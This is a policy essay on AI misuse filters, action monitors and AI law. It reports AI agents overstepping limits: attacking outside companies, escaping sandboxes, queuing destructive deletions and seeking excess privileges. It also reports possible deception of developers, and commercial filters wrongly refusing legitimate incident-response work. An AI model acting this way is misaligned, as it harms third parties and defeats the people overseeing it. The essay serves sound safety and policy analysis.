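Classifiers are separate from the model they guard. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain banned chemicals. An AI model generates practice conversations from these rules, and the classifier learns from them to distinguish allowed content from prohibited content.

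Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version of the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Its main weakness was that it judged questions and answers separately, so an attacker could sometimes make each look harmless on its own.

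The newer version checks the question and the answer together. To save compute, a small test called a probe screens all traffic by measuring patterns in the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the compute required and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The attackers found one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about five per million, compared with about 19 per million for the older design.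 One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the improvement looks real.

No developer has made a filter that cannot be bypassed. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI could still bypass every system it tested.

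### False alarms and misses

A classifier scores each request, and the developer sets the threshold score at which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others stops 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked 0.38% of the others, it would stop about 3,800 harmless ones. Most blocks are mistakes even when the classifier is very accurate, because harmful requests are rare.

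Hacking is harder to filter than weapons chemistry because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups in an explanation of the filters on Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to selected partners as Mythos 5.

| Group | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data, tampering with logs | Block |
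| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, breaking out of a sealed environment | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, and a weaker model answered them instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85% in August. Questions on virology,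 toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Other releases involve the same compromise. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic says the new version's filters are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

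### What the law requires

Few laws require filters, and those that come closest were written for content that people see or read, not for an agent that breaks into a computer. The EU's ban on nudification apps requires providers to have adequate safeguards, which can include filters. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model.

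The EU AI Act also has a broader rule that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks that arise during development. Developers can choose their own methods, and the voluntary code of practice lists input and output filters among them. It is less clear how far the duty covers a research model that never goes on sale.

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to filter requests about hacking or weapons. But in June 2026 the government used export controls to respond to a weakness in a filter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for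 everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because much weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Developers now have a strong reason to keep their filters strict, but no statute specifies how well a filter must work.

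Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It is also working towards a voluntary shared safety standard, although it says that rules for the industry should eventually become law. The scale measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could discover it. Because the scale is for misuse, it does not cover an agent that attacks an outsider without anyone tricking it.

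### Would the filters have stopped the agents?

Anthropic ran the records of its first three incidents through the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every classifier would have blocked every incident. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic removed the instructions and scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

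OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the break-in at Hugging Face. Its technical report says the filters on its commercial products would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking. In a later post about Astra, OpenAI said it believed these safeguards would have prevented the incident.

Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence that a filter built against misuse can also stop a misaligned system. But the evidence is limited because the testers had told the models to hack. The classifiers flagged many of the turns that came before the models had reached the public internet, when they were still doing roughly what the testers wanted. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers would have stopped both authorised and unauthorised attacks, but not that they can tell the two apart.

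If someone asked a misaligned agent to tidy up a database, the instructions would not reveal the misalignment. The 40% figure is more relevant to that situation than the early trigger, but the actions it covers were unusually easy to recognise as hacking.

Anthropic also tested a different kind of filter, which checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked the user to approve each risky command, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these requests, often without paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It has rules against actions such as destroying data, searching for other people's credentials and sending information outside the project, and it checks whether the user authorised the action.

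Auto mode was designed mainly for agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic thinks it would have stopped the harm in both cases. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions. That model's behaviour looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

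In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Mythos 5 made only simple changes, but Anthropic did not run enough tests to know how often it would eventually have succeeded. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person to decide, and it ends the process if nobody is available.

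Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that auto mode stopped. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In another, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to get full administrative control. Nobody involved had bad intentions, and the filter worked without an outside customer being involved. Anthropic, which sells the product, chose these examples, so they show what auto mode can do but not how often it does it.

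### Coverage times detection

The filters didn't stop the incidents because developers often run tests and research without them. If a cyber classifier triggers on the instructions for a hacking test, the test can't run and the developer won't learn how dangerous its model is. Anthropic uses neither its cyber classifiers nor auto mode in such tests because they flag so much. OpenAI also often ran training and other research work without its commercial safeguards.

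A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

share of attacks stopped = coverage × detection rate

A filter's coverage is the share of activity on which it runs. If a filter catches 95% of the attacks it checks but runs on only 30% of a developer's activity, it stops 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of attacks. Improving the detection rate to 99% raises that share to only 29.7%, while doubling the coverage raises it to 57%.

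The calculation assumes that attacks are spread evenly over filtered and unfiltered activity, but they probably aren't. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no incident as serious as the four it had already identified. All four had happened in hacking tests without filters. If unfiltered activity is also the most dangerous, a filter with 30% coverage will stop less than 28.5% of attacks.

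A law could require another safeguard whenever a developer turns off the commercial filter for a test, since requiring that filter in every test would make little sense. For example, the developer might have to run a monitor that allows attacks on the practice target but blocks any attempt to leave the test environment.

Anthropic has built monitors of this kind and says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so the next failure will test them better. AISI is introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test.

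OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". It now monitors all internal use of Astra and similar models.

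These changes are voluntary, and a law should probably specify what happens after an alert. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff on duty traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop. A monitor that blocks an action does not depend on the staff's judgment in the same way.

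### Harm made of ordinary steps

A filter that screens for the wrong thing would not help even if it ran everywhere. When Amazon's coding agent deleted a live system in December 2025, it used the kind of command that administrators use every day. Anthropic lists cloud administration as a benign activity, so a cyber classifier would have been unlikely to flag it. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also do not cover fraud, or deceiving people without malware. They might have caught the malicious code in AISI's test, but could have missed the messages from invented colleagues.

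Anthropic also tested models on software engineering, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the sealed environment they worked in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. The instructions in such tasks contain nothing about hacking that would trigger a classifier. The classifier might still detect the escape, which is on the list of things to block, but only from the action itself.

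A filter for unauthorised actions is better suited to these cases, but it must determine what the user permitted. Auto mode does this in two stages. In Anthropic's first published tests, a quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check of the flagged actions lowered false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

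In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Opus 4.7 made much the same mistake about consent when it attacked the real company.

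More recent results are better. In a study that Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, and engineers who were might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

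A misaligned model might also try to influence the filter with its explanations. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that they could lead the classifier to a worse decision. Results from the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident support this design. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

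But the result was the opposite for the internal research model. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. A developer therefore needs one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that ignores it.

Two models from the same developer may share a blind spot, which is another reason for caution about using one AI system to monitor another. Auto mode's classifier initially ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model that most often tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's later tests. This doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.6 was a bad classifier, because judging a command is a different task from carrying one out. But a law that required monitoring could also require tests for shared blind spots.

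### What the filters cost Hugging Face

Filters on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's agents, which were running without filters. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant sending large numbers of real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

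The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and the log, which contained stolen credentials, stayed on its own servers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the switch attracted more attention than the attack.

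Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. If one of those models was Claude, the block was a false alarm by Anthropic's own standard, because log analysis and incident response are both on its list of uses that the filters should allow. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. A company that has not applied in advance may also be refused during the next attack.

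In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that such restrictions may be making people less safe. He notes that open-weight Chinese models appear to have no comparable limits, and complains that Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the incident. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers, but said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

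Open-weight models are a problem for any filtering law. According to Clifford, a user can often remove their filters by changing a few lines of code, and researchers undid the refusal training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for less than $200. Downloading a model helps defenders who need to avoid false alarms, but it also means that a misaligned model may have only the filter its operator chooses to keep.

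Much of the conflict between safety and defence comes from filtering by topic. Hugging Face needed a model only to read about an attack. Auto mode lets an agent read files without review, because reading changes nothing, and checks only actions that could do damage. A rule requiring this kind of filter would have hindered Hugging Face's investigation less. It would not replace topic filters, though, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only the text.

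## How a narrow law could displace a broader one

A law against deepfakes barely changes the risk of losing control of AI. Any harm it does to safety would be political, because a legislature that has passed a narrow law may become less likely to pass a broader one, or may pass a weaker one. Researchers call this displacement or crowding out. It can happen simply because lawmakers and voters think they have dealt with AI. It doesn't require preemption, in which Congress directly overrides state laws.

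### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon thought major policy changes happen when a problem nobody can ignore coincides with a workable solution and favourable politics. He called such a moment a policy window. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, counts the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as one. Thousands of researchers signed open letters, the EU amended its planned AI Act and several governments set up AI safety institutes, but no binding international agreement followed.

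Opportunities to pass laws are also temporary. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a real solution would require, their interest declines, and the problem enters a long period of neglect with occasional revivals. A narrow law suits the alarmed stage because lawmakers can draft it quickly and it addresses the event that caused the alarm. A broader rule takes longer to write and may come to a vote after interest has declined.

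A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to events that might persuade governments to act against future superintelligence. It lists eight conditions for such a "warning shot" to succeed, including that a suitable policy already exists and has well-placed supporters, because lawmakers often respond to such events with policies that are "ready and perceived to be easy". After a misuse disaster, penalties, identity checks and filters would fit that description well.

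The post considers two such disasters. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and the obvious response would be to prepare better for pandemics, partly with the help of AI. If someone used AI to attack a power grid, governments would probably buy more AI for cyber defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly predicts that after a terrorist's bioweapon attack, AI companies could argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

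These predictions are plausible, but the LessWrong post doesn't test its claim about easy policies. It leaves that condition out of its analysis because the condition depends little on the type of disaster. It also treats the failure of "policies of first resort" as making a serious response more likely, so a narrow law could help by failing in public. But a deepfake law can achieve everything its drafters wanted and still do nothing about AI agents. Its limits would then become visible only after an agent had caused harm.

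Another post, *Warning shots*, from the newsletter The Real AI, disputes that governments need a disaster before they act. It argues that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that politicians will take AI seriously once they realise that it threatens their own lives. If that is right, the opportunity to pass broader laws may last for years, and one narrow law will not end it. But the nuclear example is also a reason for concern, because governments first used their understanding to build the bomb.

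### Four channels

The simplest way for a narrow law to displace a broader one is by using up legislative time. When a disaster puts AI on the agenda, party leaders set aside hearings and votes for it, and these go to the bill with the fewest opponents. By the time a broader bill is ready, the leaders have moved on to other issues. Early campaigners tended to count any AI regulation as a win, but Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that lawmakers' willingness to regulate AI is limited and that rules for particular products use it up. He also warns that many narrow rules may together become so burdensome that a backlash removes the useful protections along with the rest.

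A narrow bill can displace a broader one this way only if the two compete for the same legislative time. A deepfake bill that nearly everyone supports may need only a short debate, and a sponsor can sometimes attach a broader rule to a popular bill that is going to pass anyway.

A narrow law could also lead people to conclude that the problem is solved. Voters who hear that the government has acted on AI may assume that the danger is now smaller and stop asking for more. A politician who might have sponsored a broader bill would then have less to gain from it. An "AI Safety Act" that covers only scams may mislead more people than an "AI Scams Act" with the same text.

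A narrow law can also break up the coalition behind a broader one. Leicht compares AI policy to the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and mistakes it for the whole. Consumer groups see scams, biosecurity experts see pathogens and unions see lost jobs. Suppose a broad bill needs 51 votes and has 55, with 30 from members who mainly want its section on deepfakes and 25 from members who mainly fear loss of control. Opponents then offer a separate deepfake law, which passes. If ten of the 30 members then lose interest in the broad bill, it has 45 votes and fails.

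Some potential coalition partners already want to focus on other issues. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. A group with those priorities might leave a coalition once an accountability law passed. But a law that makes developers answer for their systems could itself be a broader rule, and then the group would have no reason to leave.

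The slowest way a narrow law could displace a broader one is by shaping the agency that enforces it. The agency hires people who are good at its narrow task and judges itself by how well it does that task, for example by how quickly platforms remove images. When someone later proposes a broader rule, lawmakers may decide it is unnecessary because the country already has an AI regulator, or they may give the new work to staff who have never inspected a training run. The US Federal Trade Commission, which now enforces the 48-hour takedown duty, could end up in this position.

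Downs observed that institutions founded while the public is interested in a problem usually outlast that interest. Their persistence can help as well as hurt. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. After the change, the institute still produced some of the best evidence about agents acting against outsiders, including an account of its own failed test.

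### The agenda-setter model

A model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978 helps show the effect of an earlier law. They wanted to explain how officials get voters to approve larger public budgets than most voters want. In the model, a proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a deciding voter, whose vote settles the majority. If the voter refuses, the existing law stays in place.

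Put AI laws on a line according to their strictness, with 0 for no rules at all. The deciding voter's ideal law is at 6 and the proposer's is at 10. The voter accepts a proposal *x* if it is at least as close to 6 as the existing law *q* is:

|*x* − 6| ≤ |*q* − 6|

With no law in place, *q* is 0, which is 6 below what the voter wants. The voter therefore accepts anything up to 12. The proposer offers 10, and the voter accepts it because it is only 4 stricter than they would like.

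Now suppose a scandal leads to a narrow law that voters regard as an AI safety law with a strictness of 4. The existing law is then only 2 away from the voter's ideal, so the voter accepts nothing above 8. The proposer has to settle for 8, even though nobody's opinion about AI has changed.

| Strictness of existing law | What the voter accepts | Best result for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 | 10 |
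| 2 | 2 to 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 |

In this model, a narrow law displaces a broader one only if it is good enough to make voters fairly content, so a token law with a strictness of 2 or less does not displace it.

In the model, opponents of regulation also have a reason to support a narrow law. A company that wanted no rules would still prefer 8 to 10, so if it expected a vote on a strict bill, it should welcome a law at 4 first. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a firm restrains itself to preempt public regulation and activists keep up boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

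The deciding voter gains too, since 8 is closer to 6 than 10 is. Displacement is therefore not a failure if voters understand what the narrow law does and are satisfied with it. It is a concern only if they are mistaken, for example because they believe that a law on scams also restrains AI agents.

The result changes if voters treat misuse and loss of control as separate matters. Each then has its own line, with the voter's ideal at 6 on both. The narrow law moves policy on misuse from 0 to 4 but leaves policy on loss of control at 0. When the proposer brings a bill on loss of control, the voter compares it with 0 and accepts anything up to 12, so the proposer gets 10, as before.

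Voters might also count a share *s* of the narrow law's strictness towards loss of control. They would then see the existing law as standing at 4*s* and accept no bill stricter than 12 − 4*s*. The proposer still gets 10 if *s* is at most one half, but if *s* is three quarters, the limit falls to 9.

A bill that covers both problems is more vulnerable. Suppose the voter adds up the distances on the two lines, and the narrow law has a strictness of 5. Existing law is then 1 away from the voter's ideal on misuse and 6 away on loss of control, for a total of 7. A bill that set both at 10 would be 4 away on each, for a total of 8, so the voter would reject it. Without the narrow law, the existing total would have been 12 and the same bill would have passed. The sponsor can avoid this by leaving the misuse rules at 5 and raising only the loss-of-control rules to 10, which lowers the bill's total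 to 5. Drafters of a broader rule may therefore do better if they don't reopen misuse questions that an earlier law has settled.

### Experiments on crowding out

In 2019 the behavioural researchers David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments testing whether a mild policy reduces support for a stronger one. In most of them, the stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. Under this one, electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out.

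Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In three later experiments, the researchers changed the order of the decisions instead.

| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
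| Repeat, same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, costs of the tax spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Choice with the green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Choice with a retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of decisions, general sample | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order of decisions, policy school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Participants offered the nudge could also have chosen the tax, but many did not. The two drops of about eight points in the repeat could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly solid. It appeared even among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. By contrast, deciding on the tax first had no significant effect on support for the nudge.

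The retirement row is the most useful for AI law. The retirement nudge, which addressed a different problem, did not reduce support for the carbon tax. The agenda-setter model predicts this result when voters treat two issues as separate.

The last experiment tested a remedy, which was to tell people that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions. Support for the tax fell from 70% to 60% when people decided on the nudge first, though that drop could again have been due to chance. Among those who were also told about the small effect, support was 72%, and they were about as willing to adopt the nudge as everyone else. So the sponsor of a deepfake bill could probably say that it does nothing about AI agents and still keep its votes.

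Seth Werfel, a political scientist at Stanford, found a similar effect from people's own behaviour. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Japan ran an energy-saving campaign. Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people there according to Scientific American, or about 12,000 according to Stanford News (2017). Those who reported what they had done to save energy became less supportive of government action, whatever their political ideology. Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), attributes this to a feeling that enough progress had already been made. A later experiment in the farming sector, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), found the same kind of effect after prompting people to think about cheap ways to cut emissions.

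Voluntary rules by companies can also reduce demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that push for environmental regulation. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek strict government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. The result for officials is the most relevant here because they come closest to the people who would write an AI law.

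There is also evidence for the opposite effect. Gao (2019) found that people who adopted low-carbon technology developed more favourable attitudes towards dealing with climate change. One explanation is that people like to be consistent, so after a first step they begin to see themselves as caring about the problem. But a change of attitude is not the same as support for a law, and Gao notes that there is little research on how behaviour affects support for policy.

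Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, suggests that campaigners present a small action as a step towards a larger goal, in this case limiting climate change. For AI, the equivalent would be to describe the narrow law as a first step, and name the next one, in its preamble or a sponsor's speech.

### Does the public see one AI problem or two?

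The closest evidence about AI itself comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Their three experiments in 2024 involved a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

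Stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, the stories seemed to lower people's ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. That result was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the next experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Throughout, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

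A statistical analysis of the answers also showed that people treated existential and immediate risks as two distinct groups. This suggests that the two-line version of the agenda-setter model is closer to the truth, which is encouraging for anyone who fears displacement. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, citing the study as a reason to assume that claims of distraction are generally false.

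Hoes and Gilardi's study does not settle whether a narrow law would displace a broader one. It measured whether one worry drives out another, not what happens after a government has acted on one of them. People can worry about two things separately and still feel that one "AI law" is enough for now. Participants saw no headline saying that Congress had solved anything. The published result also concerns whether attention to existential risk reduces worry about immediate harm, whereas a narrow law would address immediate harm and reduce attention to existential risk.

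### First steps that led further

Modest measures have sometimes made stricter ones easier. The Option Space describes how the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was designed to start with limited cuts and tighten them later. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. After the Chernobyl disaster seven years later, it became the model for a worldwide association.

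Existing institutions also helped after Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The Option Space doubts that governments could have acted nearly as fast without the agency. This counts against the fear that an agency set up earlier for a different task will always get in the way.

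Michael Pahle and colleagues argued in 2018 that early climate policies can remove the obstacles to stricter ones. Subsidies for solar power, for example, lower its price and create companies that profit from further climate policy. Similarly, an AI law that required filters against hacking could create a market for monitoring software, and companies that already ran it for customers would find it cheaper to extend it to their own tests.

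But these first steps mostly dealt with the same danger as the later ones. Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals led to tighter limits on the same kind of chemicals, and inspections of American reactors led to inspections of foreign reactors. A criminal penalty for fake nudes addresses a different danger than a duty to contain AI agents, so tightening the first would not produce the second. The Option Space also chose well-known cases that often come up in debates about AI, so its examples don't show how often a modest first step was also the last. Outbreaks of SARS and Ebola, for instance, brought calls for better preparation but no new binding treaty before COVID-19.

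### From climate policy to AI law

The climate experiments apply only partly to AI. One reason is that different people would pay. A carbon tax raises prices for the people who answered the survey, and they rated it as much more painful than the nudge. In the last of Hagmann's experiments, telling participants that the revenue could lower other taxes restored support for the carbon tax as effectively as telling them that the nudge was weak. Most voters would never notice the cost of a sealed test environment at OpenAI, so they have less reason to favor a cheaper substitute. AI companies have more reason to, as do lawmakers who fear slowing the industry. If a narrow AI law displaces a broader one, it will probably be due more to lobbying and the legislative calendar than to public opinion.

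Werfel's result is the hardest to apply to AI laws. The people in his surveys had made an effort themselves and felt they had done their share, whereas a voter whose representatives pass a fraud bill has done nothing. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are closer to the AI case, because AI developers, too, have taken voluntary measures, such as adding new monitors, in response to the summer incidents. But the effect in those experiments was strongest when the whole industry joined, and AI companies rarely act together; xAI is missing even from the EU's code on marking AI content.

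All the experiments also measured opinions within a single survey. Hagmann and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how well their effect would survive the months or years it takes to make a law. Another incident may happen in that time. Someone who felt in June 2026 that a fraud law was enough could have changed their mind in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The risk should also differ between the five remedies. Few people would mistake a ban on fake nudes for control over AI agents, so the share of credit voters give it, *s* in the model, is probably close to zero. A law that required filters against hacking would get much more credit, and would deserve some of it, since Anthropic's own filters would have blocked its agents' attacks if they had been switched on. Displacement does the most damage where a law gets more credit than it deserves. A filter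 law that exempted internal testing would be an example, because the public could reasonably think it prevented incidents like those of 2026, even though those incidents began in internal testing.

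## State frontier laws and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed the closest thing the United States has to broader AI rules. Their laws cover disasters that no human intended and apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Congress could preempt the main parts of all three with a single statute. This would displace broader rules more directly than voters losing interest would, because it would remove rules that already exist.

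### Three laws on one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

All three concern "catastrophic risk". In the California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must be doing one of three things:

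- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Only the weapons clause implies a person who wants to cause the harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost identical wording, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition the same way.

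In California and New York, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Illinois goes further than both by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

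These laws avoid two of the three weaknesses of narrow remedies, because they apply even without an ill-intentioned person or outside customer, and they cover internal use. It is less clear whether they work when a model acts against them. The duties fall on the company, so they do not depend on the model's cooperation, but a company can report only what it notices. OpenAI, for example, took a week to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

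The laws also leave each company to decide what is safe enough. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address but prescribes no particular safeguard for any of them. If a company promises to run hacking tests only on sealed networks, California can fine it for breaking that promise, but it can't fine a company for never making one.

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes a very capable model trained with less computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw this weakness in rules of this kind. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to.

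### Did SB 53 require reports of the summer incidents?

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when the agents attacked outsiders in 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and four kinds of event count as such an incident.

| Event | Did it happen in summer 2026? |
|---|---|
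| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), resulting in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No, the damage was far below the thresholds |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly, in OpenAI's case |

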